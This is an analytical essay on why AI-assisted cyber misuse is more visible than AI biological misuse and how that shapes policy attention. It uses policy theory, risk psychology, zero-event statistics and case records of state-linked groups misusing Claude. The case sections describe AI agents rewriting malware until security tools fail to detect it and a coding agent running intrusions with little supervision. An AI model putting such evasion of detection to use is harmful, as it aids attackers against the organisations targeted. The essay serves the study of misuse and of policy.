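# The visibility of AI cyber misuse and AI biological misuse, and its effect on policy attention

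## The claim and what it tries to explain

People can use AI systems to break into computers and to try to make biological weapons, but the two kinds of misuse leave very different traces. When a criminal breaks into a company's network with a chatbot's help, the company has server logs, a measurable loss and often a report to file. When someone asks the same chatbot about a dangerous pathogen, gets stuck and gives up, nobody has a loss to report, and at most a conversation remains on the AI company's servers.

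One explanation of recent AI policy is that AI cyber misuse rose on the agenda after 2024 because outsiders could see it, not because it was more dangerous than AI biological misuse. Cyber misuse here means people using AI systems to break into, damage or steal from computer systems, and biological misuse means people using them to help make, obtain or use harmful pathogens or toxins.

The shift is easiest to see in Washington. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required an assessment of how AI could increase biological risk, as *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) notes. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, but the team dwindled after Donald Trump returned to office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). On 2 June 2026,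 Trump issued an order under which agencies decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by looking at its advanced cyber capabilities, as the law firm McDermott describes in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. By that summer, the AI company Anthropic's Mythos model had put AI cyber risk at the top of the US AI policy agenda, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk.

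### What makes a misuse observable

Observability is how likely a misuse, or the ability to commit it, is to leave evidence that outsiders can find, check and count. Evidence that has been found can still be hard to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request the company blocked in May 2026 for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more harmful. Anthropic had the text of the request and could see that the work was meant for a military research institute, but the same kind of research can lead to vaccines, and the company does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Outsiders can check even less, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

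Observability also differs from frequency, since a kind of attack can be rare but impossible to miss, or common but well hidden. People who say there have been few biological attacks are not always saying that such attacks are hard to see.

Evidence reaches outsiders through three channels: incidents, tests and provider telemetry.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, held 5,499 reports covering 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026. A break-in at a company can be recorded there, but the abandoned conversation about a pathogen almost certainly won't be, because nobody was harmed or nearly harmed.

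Even in a cyber incident, though, AI's role may be hard to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their attacks. It also finds that incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to establish confidently what AI contributed. A company with server logs can prove a break-in much more easily than it can prove that a chatbot helped. A rise in recorded attacks may be due to AI, better detection or something unrelated.

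Tests measure the ability to do harm, whether or not anyone has used it. This ability is fairly easy to measure in software, because a tester can plant flaws in a real program and count how many an AI system finds. In a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, one system working on its own found 77% of the planted flaws and some that nobody had planted. A biologist cannot do the same with a real weapon. Bengio and colleagues explain that running or publishing such a study could violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Researchers therefore often measure how much AI helps with harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind, and then have to argue about how close the resemblance is. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said measurement is also difficult because biological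 data are uncertain, results vary from one setting to another, and much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work.

Provider telemetry is an AI or security company's records of how people use or attack its products. Anthropic says in *Threat Intelligence* that its staff look for suspicious activity using detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, then investigate it and, where they can, identify who was behind it. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. On biology, it published five case studies in September 2026 and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development.

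Telemetry is the only channel that could reveal the abandoned conversation. But it covers only the company's own customers, and outsiders see only what the company publishes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can freely copy, can run it offline, where no provider keeps a record. This gap affects both kinds of misuse, but it matters less for cyber because a victim may still notice the attack.

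### Uplift, dual use and policy attention

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Suppose 10 out of 100 beginners can finish some laboratory task with a search engine, and 12 out of 100 can with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 2 in 100, even though 12 people succeeded with it. An uplift study makes this comparison with real participants, and the baseline is usually ordinary internet access.

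"Uplift" means slightly different things in the two fields. For cyber operations, Anthropic uses it to mean "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and looks at the speed, scale and depth of real attacks. SecureBio uses it to mean the extent to which a model helps people toward pathogens or toxins that could credibly cause mass harm. Anthropic can discuss harm already done because there are victims and stolen files to examine, though it still has to guess what the attackers would have managed without AI. In biology, the comparison is between what somebody might manage with AI and what they might manage without it.

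Dual-use knowledge or work can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and it is common in both cybersecurity and biology. The same skill at finding software flaws lets a defender fix them and an attacker exploit them. One attacker in Anthropic's case studies claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Still, once someone has stolen a company's data and demanded money for it, their purpose is fairly clear. In biology, the purpose can stay unclear for years. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If people inside a weapons programme could not tell what it was for, an AI company reading some of their questions would also struggle to tell.

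Policy attention is the space, time, money and rules that governments and AI companies give to a risk. For example, the June 2026 order (Federal Register, 2026) covers funding for AI that detects software vulnerabilities, hiring cybersecurity specialists, and a process for deploying frontier models in which the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, have leading roles. Researchers can also measure attention by counting how often laws and policies mention each risk.

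These measures can move in different directions, as they did in 2025. White House biosecurity staff were leaving while several AI companies were adding safeguards to new models. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies did so because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts to discuss using AI for biological defence. Anyone who says that biology lost attention after 2024 should therefore say whose attention they mean. The staffing figures are also only a rough guide, because the biosecurity cuts came amid wider reorganisations and cuts to public health and science, and officials may have made them without any view about AI.

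### Three links that can fail separately

Spelled out, the claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. Cyber misuse is easier to observe than biological misuse.
2. What people can observe gets policy attention.
3. Relative danger does not explain the shift toward cyber equally well.

The claim about observation looks the safest, but its support depends on the kind of evidence. Incidents support it strongly. Tests support it less clearly, because biology has plenty of scores too. On one benchmark of troubleshooting in virology, an OpenAI model did better than 94% of the experts, a figure as easy to quote to a minister as any from cybersecurity. But biology has no agreed way to estimate the chance of an attack from such a score. Cybersecurity has the same problem to a lesser degree, since good results on isolated tasks don't always carry over to real networks.

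One can accept all this and still doubt that observation drives attention. The 2023 executive order gave biology a prominent place when there was hardly any real-world evidence of AI biological misuse, so officials can evidently act on forecasts and expert worry. A defender of the claim can reply that this kind of attention is easier to lose, or that cyber overtook biology only once there was much more cyber misuse to observe. Either reply might be right, but each adds something to the original claim, and a permanent difference in visibility cannot by itself explain why attention shifted when it did.

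Relative danger is how the expected harm of one risk compares with that of another, counting both likelihood and severity. A type of attack that has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year and would kill a million people has the same expected annual death toll as one that kills a thousand people every year. The first would probably go unseen for decades while the second would constantly be in the news, so a risk can be nearly invisible and still be as dangerous as a highly visible one.

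But danger and visibility can also rise together. A model that becomes better at hacking is more dangerous, and it is also easier to demonstrate, because testers can run it on real software and count the flaws it finds. If officials then pay more attention to hacking, they may be reacting to the demonstration or to the danger, and we can't tell which from the timing alone. The claim fails if the danger from AI hacking grew enough, relative to the biological danger, to explain the change in policy.

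### Who asserts which link

SecureBio makes the most direct statement about observation, calling biological capability risk "harder to observe, measure, and understand than cyber risk". It reasons that in cybersecurity a model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and act inside digital systems. In biology a person must still get materials and equipment and do the physical work, so danger is likely to build up gradually, without a single clear threshold. SecureBio also asserts something close to the link between observation and attention when it writes that policymakers often respond after a release, a demonstration or a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) takes them by surprise. Surprise is not the same as observability, but a risk that nobody can see is unlikely to surprise many people. SecureBio builds biological tests and wants federal support for independent testing,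 so it has an interest in arguing that biology is under-measured.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, Rebecca Hersman (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, which are "common and fairly predictable", with demonstrable biological cases, which are rare. Channels for sharing information about cyber threats are fairly well developed, she writes, while government and industry have no ready-made equivalent for biology, and much of what governments know about biological threats is classified. This supports the claim that cyber misuse is easier to observe. Hersman also writes that Mythos galvanised the national security community, which supports part of the link to attention, although the community was reacting to a model's ability and not to an attack. She expects the focus on cyber to be short-lived as models cross other thresholds, which is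 hard to square with the view that visibility alone determines attention.

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that for cybersecurity "there's this huge sample size of both successful and failed cyberattacks", while for biological attacks there are "less than a couple dozen throughout all of history". With so few cases, Batalis argued, nobody can tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people from using biological weapons, or how much an AI system that supplies knowledge would change. This comparison bears only on the link about observation, and it covers attacks of every kind, with or without AI. It also measures only how often attacks happen, which leaves open whether biological attempts are hidden or simply very few. Participants at a 2026 workshop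 held by the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were also puzzled by the near absence of biological attacks, which CGSR (2026) reports "has no good explanation", given that the technical barriers seem low.

None of the three says outright that biology gets less attention because it is harder to see. The closest statement comes from the reporter Dustin Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article from September 2026. He wrote that biological misuse had gained less attention as an existential risk than catastrophic cyberattacks or AI agents that defy human intentions, in part because past examples came from research settings and not from the real world. This is one sentence of background, and Volz offers no further evidence for it.

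There is even less evidence on which risk is more dangerous. SecureBio calls biological risks self-replicating and "offense-dominant", meaning that attackers have the advantage over defenders. This suggests it would not accept that hacking rose on the agenda because it is worse. However, SecureBio doesn't estimate the expected harm of either risk, and neither do Hersman or Batalis. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, said that for biology "the ultimate fears are a ways out" in the Washington Post report on bioweapons defences that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. If Grant is right, officials had a reason other than visibility to deal with hacking first.

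## Theory: why visible events draw attention, and what an absence of events shows

Political scientists have long asked why governments take up some problems and not others, and most of their answers involve visible events. The usual starting point is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which describes three streams flowing through a political system at once, mostly independently of each other. The problem stream is the recognition that policymakers need to deal with some situation, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). The policy stream contains the solutions specialists have been working on, and the politics stream includes elections and the public mood.

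DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write that Kingdon's framework applies when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. AI misuse fits this description well. An official can see a model that finds software flaws as an aid to criminals, a military asset or a tool for defenders, and each view suggests a different policy.

### Indicators, focusing events and windows

Officials can notice a problem through an indicator, a number tracked over time, such as the unemployment rate. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of opioid addiction, which drew more attention from policymakers after doctors reported a rise in deaths in the early 2000s. But many indicators change without drawing any response. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, quoted in the same text, writes that interest groups, agencies and others use such figures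 to "advance their preferred policy ideas".

Officials may also notice a problem because of a focusing event, which is sudden, rare and harmful. According to the article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, these events can reveal present and possible future harms, and can mobilise people to fix the policy failures behind them. Their effect differs between periods and policy fields, so a large cyberattack may not change AI policy even if a large accident once changed the rules in another industry.

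AI cyber misuse can produce both indicators and focusing events. Analysts can count the incidents each quarter, and any one of them might be severe enough to be a focusing event. AI biological misuse produces very few of either. Its best indicators are test scores, which are harder to explain to a minister than a count of victims. The focusing event would be a biological attack, which policy is supposed to prevent.

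A demonstration, in which someone shows publicly that an AI system can do something dangerous, doesn't quite fit the definition of a focusing event. It may be sudden and rare, but nobody has been harmed yet. If a demonstration changes policy anyway, visible danger was enough without visible damage. That matters for biology, where people can stage demonstrations with harmless materials long before an attack.

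Attention alone doesn't produce a policy. Kingdon argued that the three streams have to meet during a "window of opportunity", when people care about the problem, a workable solution exists and policymakers have a motive to choose it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close unused because attention moves to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch. So it helps to have a solution ready beforehand.

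Some of the shift toward cyber may be due to the availability of ready proposals rather than the visibility of events. Governments already had agencies that handle software flaws and channels for sharing threat information, so officials worried about AI hacking had proposals they could approve. If biology had no equally ready proposal, cyber could have gained more rules even if officials were equally worried about both. A difference in the number of laws and orders therefore doesn't by itself show a difference in attention.

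### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon's windows explain single decisions better than they explain why a whole field stays quiet for years and then changes all at once. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) argue in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that it happens because "attention spans are limited in governments just as they are in people".

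Governments leave most issues to small communities of specialists, which together handle thousands at once. Policy changes slowly within each community because the same people bargain over the same questions and tend to dampen pressure for change. Congress and the president can consider only a few prominent issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, new participants get involved, often wanting change. A small development can then have large effects because press coverage, hearings and public concern reinforce one another.

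Baumgartner and colleagues use federal crime policy in the United States as an example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime itself was rising, and many cities had riots, but Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which of the three measures of attention was the primary cause. The same difficulty applies to AI, where press stories, hearings and company announcements can all increase within weeks of each other.

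Their theory also allows for sudden policy shifts without a single large event. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. Most grains do nothing, and then one starts a landslide. A hundred modest cyber incidents could work this way, and it would be a mistake to credit the hundredth with the whole change. There are fewer biological incidents, so on this theory a sudden shift in biological policy depends more on a single large event.

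Policy attention also depends on how people picture an issue. Specialists kept control of civilian nuclear power while the public associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. They began to lose control when opponents presented it as dangerous and environmentally damaging. An accident can change how people picture an issue, but opponents' arguments can too, so visible events are one of several routes to the top of the agenda.

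### Why easy examples seem likely

Psychologists explain the weight of visible events more specifically through the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it's much easier to think of words that start with K than words with K third, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. Paying people for accuracy in another version of the experiment made no difference.

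The heuristic usually works, because frequent things are easier to remember. In another experiment, people heard a recording of paired personality traits, with each pair repeated one to four times, and then judged how often each pair had come up. Their answers were generally accurate, but they slightly and systematically overestimated pairs that go together naturally, such as "selfish" and "greedy", compared with pairs like "humble" and "messy". An official who relies on memorable cases could similarly be roughly right about which attacks are common but still overestimate the ones that make a good story.

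The risk of a rare catastrophe is harder to judge because people may have no examples to remember. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood planning by Robert Kates, who found managers to be "very much prisoners of their experience". The largest recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. If AI policymakers behave the same way, they will prepare for hacks similar to those they have seen and neglect a biological attack worse than any on record.

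Imagined events can also be available. When an event seems unique, people try to imagine how it could come about, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that one compelling scenario can make it seem probable. Their example is a film about an accidental nuclear war, which can raise a viewer's estimate of the chance of one. A story about a lone extremist who uses a chatbot to make a virus could do the same, so availability can also draw attention to biological misuse.

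Individual psychology doesn't explain why many people become worried about the same thing at once. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, proposed that this happens through a self-reinforcing process called an availability cascade. Some people express a belief about a risk. Others, who know little about it, adopt the belief because they assume the speakers know something, and still others go along with it to avoid disapproval. Each new person who expresses the belief makes the risk more prominent and so more plausible to the next listener. A striking event usually starts the process, but activists, companies and officials can also try to start it by drawing attention to selected cases.

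Kuran and Sunstein regard some of this as reasonable. Someone with little information has good reason to learn from others, and a campaign can alert the public to a long-neglected problem. But a cascade makes it harder to judge how much evidence there is. If twenty officials mention AI hacking after reading the same company report, a newcomer may think there are twenty independent sources when there is only one.

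### Dread without events

People worried about AI and biology in 2023 despite a lack of vivid cases, and the psychologist Paul Slovic's work helps to explain why. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards and found that two broad qualities, dread and the unknown, captured much of how people saw them. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. It scores high on the unknown if it is new, people can't see it at work, or its harm comes late. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded.

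An engineered pathogen has nearly all of these traits. It is invisible, symptoms appear after a delay, and it could spread beyond anyone's control. So Slovic's findings predict strong concern about biological misuse even with no events at all. They also cut against the simplest version of the visibility claim, because here being unable to see a hazard makes people more afraid of it. (The invisibility in question is that of the germ. Whether outsiders can find evidence of an attempted attack is a separate matter, although the two often go together.)

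Kuran and Sunstein give a longer list of traits that make a risk less acceptable to the public. Biological misuse better fits the traits of being uncontrollable, irreversible and poorly understood, while hacking better fits those of having identifiable victims, immediate effects and a history of accidents. The list doesn't weight these traits, so it cannot show which risk should worry people more overall. At most, it suggests that imagination alone can more easily sustain concern about biological misuse, while incidents regularly reinforce concern about hacking.

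These findings are about ordinary people, but officials, company staff and technical advisers make most AI policy. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) started from this difference between experts and the public, asking why risks that technical experts consider minor often provoke strong public concern. Experts may well rely less on vivid cases when they have data, but expertise doesn't remove the problem. Viscusi and Gayer give examples of government policies that show behavioural biases, and experts on biological misuse have very little data.

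Another objection is that values shape which dangers people take seriously. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, argue that decisions about regulating risk also endorse one contested cultural vision or another. On this view, two governments could respond differently to the same cyber incidents because they disagree about the role of the state. A change of government, such as the one in the United States in January 2025, would then confound any claim about visibility's effect on policy attention.

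### What three quiet years show

How reassuring is it that nobody has seen an AI-assisted biological attack? Suppose that attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, and that outsiders detect each one with probability *d*. Over *T* years they should expect to see *r* × *d* × *T* attacks. In the standard model of rare, independent events (the Poisson distribution), the chance of seeing none is e^(−*r* × *d* × *T*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when *r* × *d* × *T* is about 3, so:

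upper bound on *r* ≈ 3 / (*T* × *d*)

If three years pass with no observed attacks and detection is perfect, the upper bound on the rate is one attack a year. The bound rises to two a year if outsiders detect half of all attacks, and to 100 a year if they detect one in a hundred.

Doctors call this reasoning the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that when a complication hasn't occurred in *n* operations, its true risk could still be as high as 3/*n* (for *n* above 30). A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can't rule out a death rate of 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For biological attacks, these questions are about *d* and *T*.

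*d* is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on what counts as an attack. A large outbreak would be hard to miss, though investigators might struggle to show that it was deliberate or that AI had helped. An attempt abandoned at home might leave no trace for outsiders to find. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary is at least rare there. If only 10% report this and the rest say nothing, it's much harder to tell how common burglary is, and the evidence on failed biological attempts looks more like this second case.

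Even with perfect detection, a few years without an attack are weak evidence about the rate of a rare catastrophe. The chance of three years without an attack would be 97% if the true rate were one in 100 years, and 99.7% if it were one in 1,000 years. Expected harm would be ten times higher at the first rate, but three years without an attack would barely help distinguish the two. It would take 300 years without an attack to bring the upper bound down to one in 100 years.

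One attack a year is the rate above which the absence of observed attacks becomes hard to explain, which does not make it a sensible estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds in further predictions or decisions can backfire. An example would be multiplying this bound by the deaths from a pandemic to get an expected loss. They recommend starting with a prior probability distribution based on everything already known about the event, then updating it to account for the absence of observed attacks.

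For example, imagine an analyst who expects about one attack in 100 years but is very unsure (formally, her prior for *r* is an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01). After the quiet period, her new mean is 1/(100 + *T* × *d*). With three years and perfect detection, that is one attack in 103 years, so her estimate has barely changed. A colleague who had expected one attack a year, with the same kind of uncertainty, should now expect about one every four years, or one every two and a half years if *d* is 0.5. People who predicted frequent attacks should therefore change their minds after a quiet period, but people who were worried about a rare disaster have hardly any reason to relax.

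Cyber misuse has the opposite statistical problem. Suppose someone has collected 400 cases of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The sampling error of a count is usually about its square root, which here is 20 cases, or 5%. That figure doesn't account for how the cases were found. If the collector found 80% of all such attacks, the true number is 500, and if the collector found 20%, it is 2,000. The count could also rise even if attacks didn't, because companies had started asking about AI in their investigations. And if one gang was behind 60 of the cases, those cases aren't independent, so the sampling error is larger than 5%.

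The count of AI cyberattacks is still useful because it gives a minimum for how often they happen, provided the cases are real and AI played a part in them. Three years without an observed AI-enabled biological attack give only a maximum. Comparing the two figures directly would be a mistake, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that using the rule of three to compare risks can lead to incoherent assessments. Neither figure measures how much harm an average attack does.

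### Evidence or bias

Officials can have good reason to pay more attention to a risk after a visible event. Suppose an official doubted that criminals could use AI to break into companies, then read a well-documented case in which they did. The official ought to become more worried about hacking, because the case is new evidence. Biology produced no comparable case, so a gap in attention could open up without the availability heuristic or any other error in reasoning.

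On the other reading, attention grows more than the cases justify because they are easy to see and remember. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, says that availability can make some risks stand out "whatever their actual magnitude". The two readings are hard to tell apart from outside, since attention rises after a visible event in either case.

How officials respond to an absence of known incidents is probably the best way to distinguish proper updating from bias. An official who is updating properly asks how likely it is that a biological attempt would have come to light and, if that is unlikely, takes little comfort from three years without a known attempt. This official might also fund better detection and testing, since the lack of evidence is itself a problem. A biased official concludes that there have been no attempts because none have been seen. Budgets and speeches sometimes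 show which kind of reasoning an official is using.

The first proof that AI can help carry out some kind of attack is very informative, but the fiftieth similar case is much less so unless attacks are becoming more frequent or more damaging. Attention that jumps with every well-publicised repeat therefore looks like bias, as does a larger response to a dramatic story than to a dull technical report containing the same facts. An experimenter could test the effect of presentation by giving officials identical evidence in vivid and plain versions.

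These tests are harder to apply to a real government than in theory. A single official may update correctly while the government as a whole overreacts, because officials copy each other. An official can also believe that biology is the more dangerous risk but still spend the week on hacking, because there are patches to install and victims to help. That may be a good use of the week, but it still leaves biology with less attention.

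### Where visibility and danger predict different things

Because danger and visibility can rise together, the claim that visibility explains the shift and the rival claim that officials were responding to danger often predict the same thing. They come apart in a few places:

1. **Timing.** If visibility drives attention, it should rise after an attack or an ability becomes public, even when the attack or ability is months old. If danger drives it, officials who see unpublished test results or intelligence should move earlier, when the ability itself improves. A delay of a few weeks fits either explanation, since officials need time to learn about a danger.

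2. **Demonstrations.** A public demonstration should get a much larger response than a technical report of the same result, if visibility is what counts. A striking biological demonstration should then do about as well as a striking cyber one. If officials are following danger, their response should depend on how far the result changes informed estimates of harm, and it shouldn't matter much whether there was a good show.

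3. **Newly visible biological cases.** When a company publishes cases that had been sitting in its private records, outsiders can see more, but the underlying danger is the same as it was the day before. A sharp rise in attention to biology would support the visibility explanation, particularly if experts said the cases hadn't changed their estimates. If there is no rise, either visibility matters less than the claim needs or the cases were too ambiguous to count as visible.

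4. **Other visible harms.** AI-assisted fraud leaves victims and bank records too. If being easy to see were enough, fraud should have climbed the agenda along with hacking. If it stayed well below, then officials must also be weighing something else, such as how bad the worst case could be.

5. **Quiet periods.** Imagine a year with no major AI-assisted cyberattack in which models keep getting better at hacking. Attention should fade if it depends on visible attacks, and hold steady or grow if it follows danger. New hearings and press coverage would be the things to watch here, because agencies and rules set up during a burst of attention tend to outlast it.

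## Case records of AI cyber misuse

The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may notice strange traffic or missing data and call in a security company, or the AI company may notice what its customer is doing. In 2026, investigators on the victims' side and at an AI company described the same attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, so it is possible to compare what each group could see.

### One case from both ends

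GTG-20006 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group) is Anthropic's label for a group it found abusing AI, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. One of the operators is a Russian speaker who uses the name "JackPoterz". Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that the group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets and building fake login pages to running commands on victims' computers and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, although a person still decided whom to attack. The group also had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rewrite it until it went undetected.

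From the group's activity on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, investigators also counted more than 20 organisations in its plans, scans and live attacks, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In some cases the group only scanned email and remote access systems. In others it stole large amounts of data, including mail records from at least eight organisations, the full development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Counting scans as attacks therefore gives a much higher total than counting only thefts.

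The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and sent guests' traffic to its own servers. People outside Anthropic could see this part. The security company ReliaQuest was the first to publish, on 23 July 2026. In *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues found tampered equipment in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia, worked out how the attackers redirected traffic, and listed web addresses they controlled. They did not mention any use of AI by the attackers. The methods reminded them of APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, although these attackers seemed less careful.

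Microsoft (2026) published a report eight days later and named the campaign CaptiveCrunch. Its analysts blamed a branch of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. That is a different agency from the one behind APT28. The two teams agreed on how the attacks worked but not on who was responsible. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out the disagreement.

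Microsoft also said that the attackers had used AI in a significant portion of their operations. The clearest evidence it gave was the style of one malicious program, which had tidy code and full explanatory comments. Microsoft's analysts wrote that this suggested the author "might have leveraged AI-assisted code generation". This evidence is fairly weak, because some human programmers also write this way. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so it may have known more than it published, and its report is not fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's.

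Outsiders can check the attack itself much better than the AI's part in it. Microsoft listed 12 indicators of compromise, traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints, and dated the first sighting of each, from 27 February to 23 July 2026. All four domains and all three server addresses in ReliaQuest's list also appear in Microsoft's. A company whose employee stayed at an affected hotel can search its logs for these traces. A match would be good evidence of contact with the attackers, but the company still wouldn't know whether they used AI.

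Anthropic's account came last, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported it on 10 September. Anthropic cited Microsoft's report as describing the same method and said that its own attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The similar program names are a small piece of supporting evidence, since Anthropic lists one of the group's malicious programs as "CloudSyncSvc" and Microsoft describes one that poses as a "Cloud Sync Service".

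If the group had instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, ReliaQuest could have written the same report, and Microsoft could still have guessed from the style of the code that AI was used. But nobody could have described the agents that rewrote the malware. The hotel case is therefore good evidence that cyberattacks are easy to observe, but much weaker evidence that AI's role in them is easy to observe.

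### What the banned accounts show

Single cases cannot show how common AI cyber misuse is, or whether it is getting worse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tried to find out from the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations. They scored each user from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential effects.

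The share of users with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they admit that better detection may have contributed to the increase. But they also found that the mix of requests changed. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and for help automating data theft by 6.2%, while requests for help building attack tools fell by 12%. Better detection could easily produce more cases without changing the mix, so this is some evidence of a real shift. It isn't conclusive, because investigators could also have become better at spotting people already inside a network.

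The 56% has other limitations. Guru and colleagues picked accounts that had enough detail to classify, so these users may not resemble the ones Anthropic banned on thinner evidence, let alone the ones it missed. The score also includes harm that might have happened. Claude itself graded the users' technical sophistication, but when Guru and colleagues removed that part of the score, the ranking of the 832 users hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.96).

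Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the phone company's yearly study of data breaches, used 11 months of the same data, covering 793 users. Fewer than 1% of them, or seven people at most, were in the high or critical risk categories. So the rise from 33% to 56% was almost entirely a move from low to medium risk. That might still matter a lot if there are many medium-risk attackers, but it was not a large increase in users like GTG-20006.

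Most of the activity was also preparation. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of users wanted help developing attack tools, while only 54 of the 832 used AI to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 users. A banned account is evidence that somebody tried to misuse a model, but many of these attempts may have had no victim.

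Verizon's main dataset covers victims. It contains more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, with contributions from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and investigators. Verizon's researchers had doubted for a couple of years that attackers' use of AI would make a measurable difference, and the comparison with Anthropic's data gave them some support. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone with a false message, made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a network, but its share of actual breaches stayed at 16%.

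AI may still have made a difference to phishing. The share could stay the same while the number of breaches grew, and Verizon does not cover fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might help attackers most. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI. Both findings can be true, since an organisation's other defences can stop a breach after someone clicks.

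Exploiting software flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted entry methods. It also became the most common way into a victim's network, at 31% of breaches in Verizon's data. These figures do not show that the same people were behind the AI-assisted activity and the breaches. Verizon's data also end in November 2025, before most of the cases in Anthropic's September report.

### How much of the work AI did

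The best-known case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. According to The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group*, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the campaign.

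GTG-1002 connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security testing tools and let it work through a victim's network with little supervision. People chose the overall direction and gave the order to download the stolen data. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, even though it used only 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. They argue that the group was dangerous because of how it linked the techniques together, which let the AI move from one stage to the next without waiting for a person.

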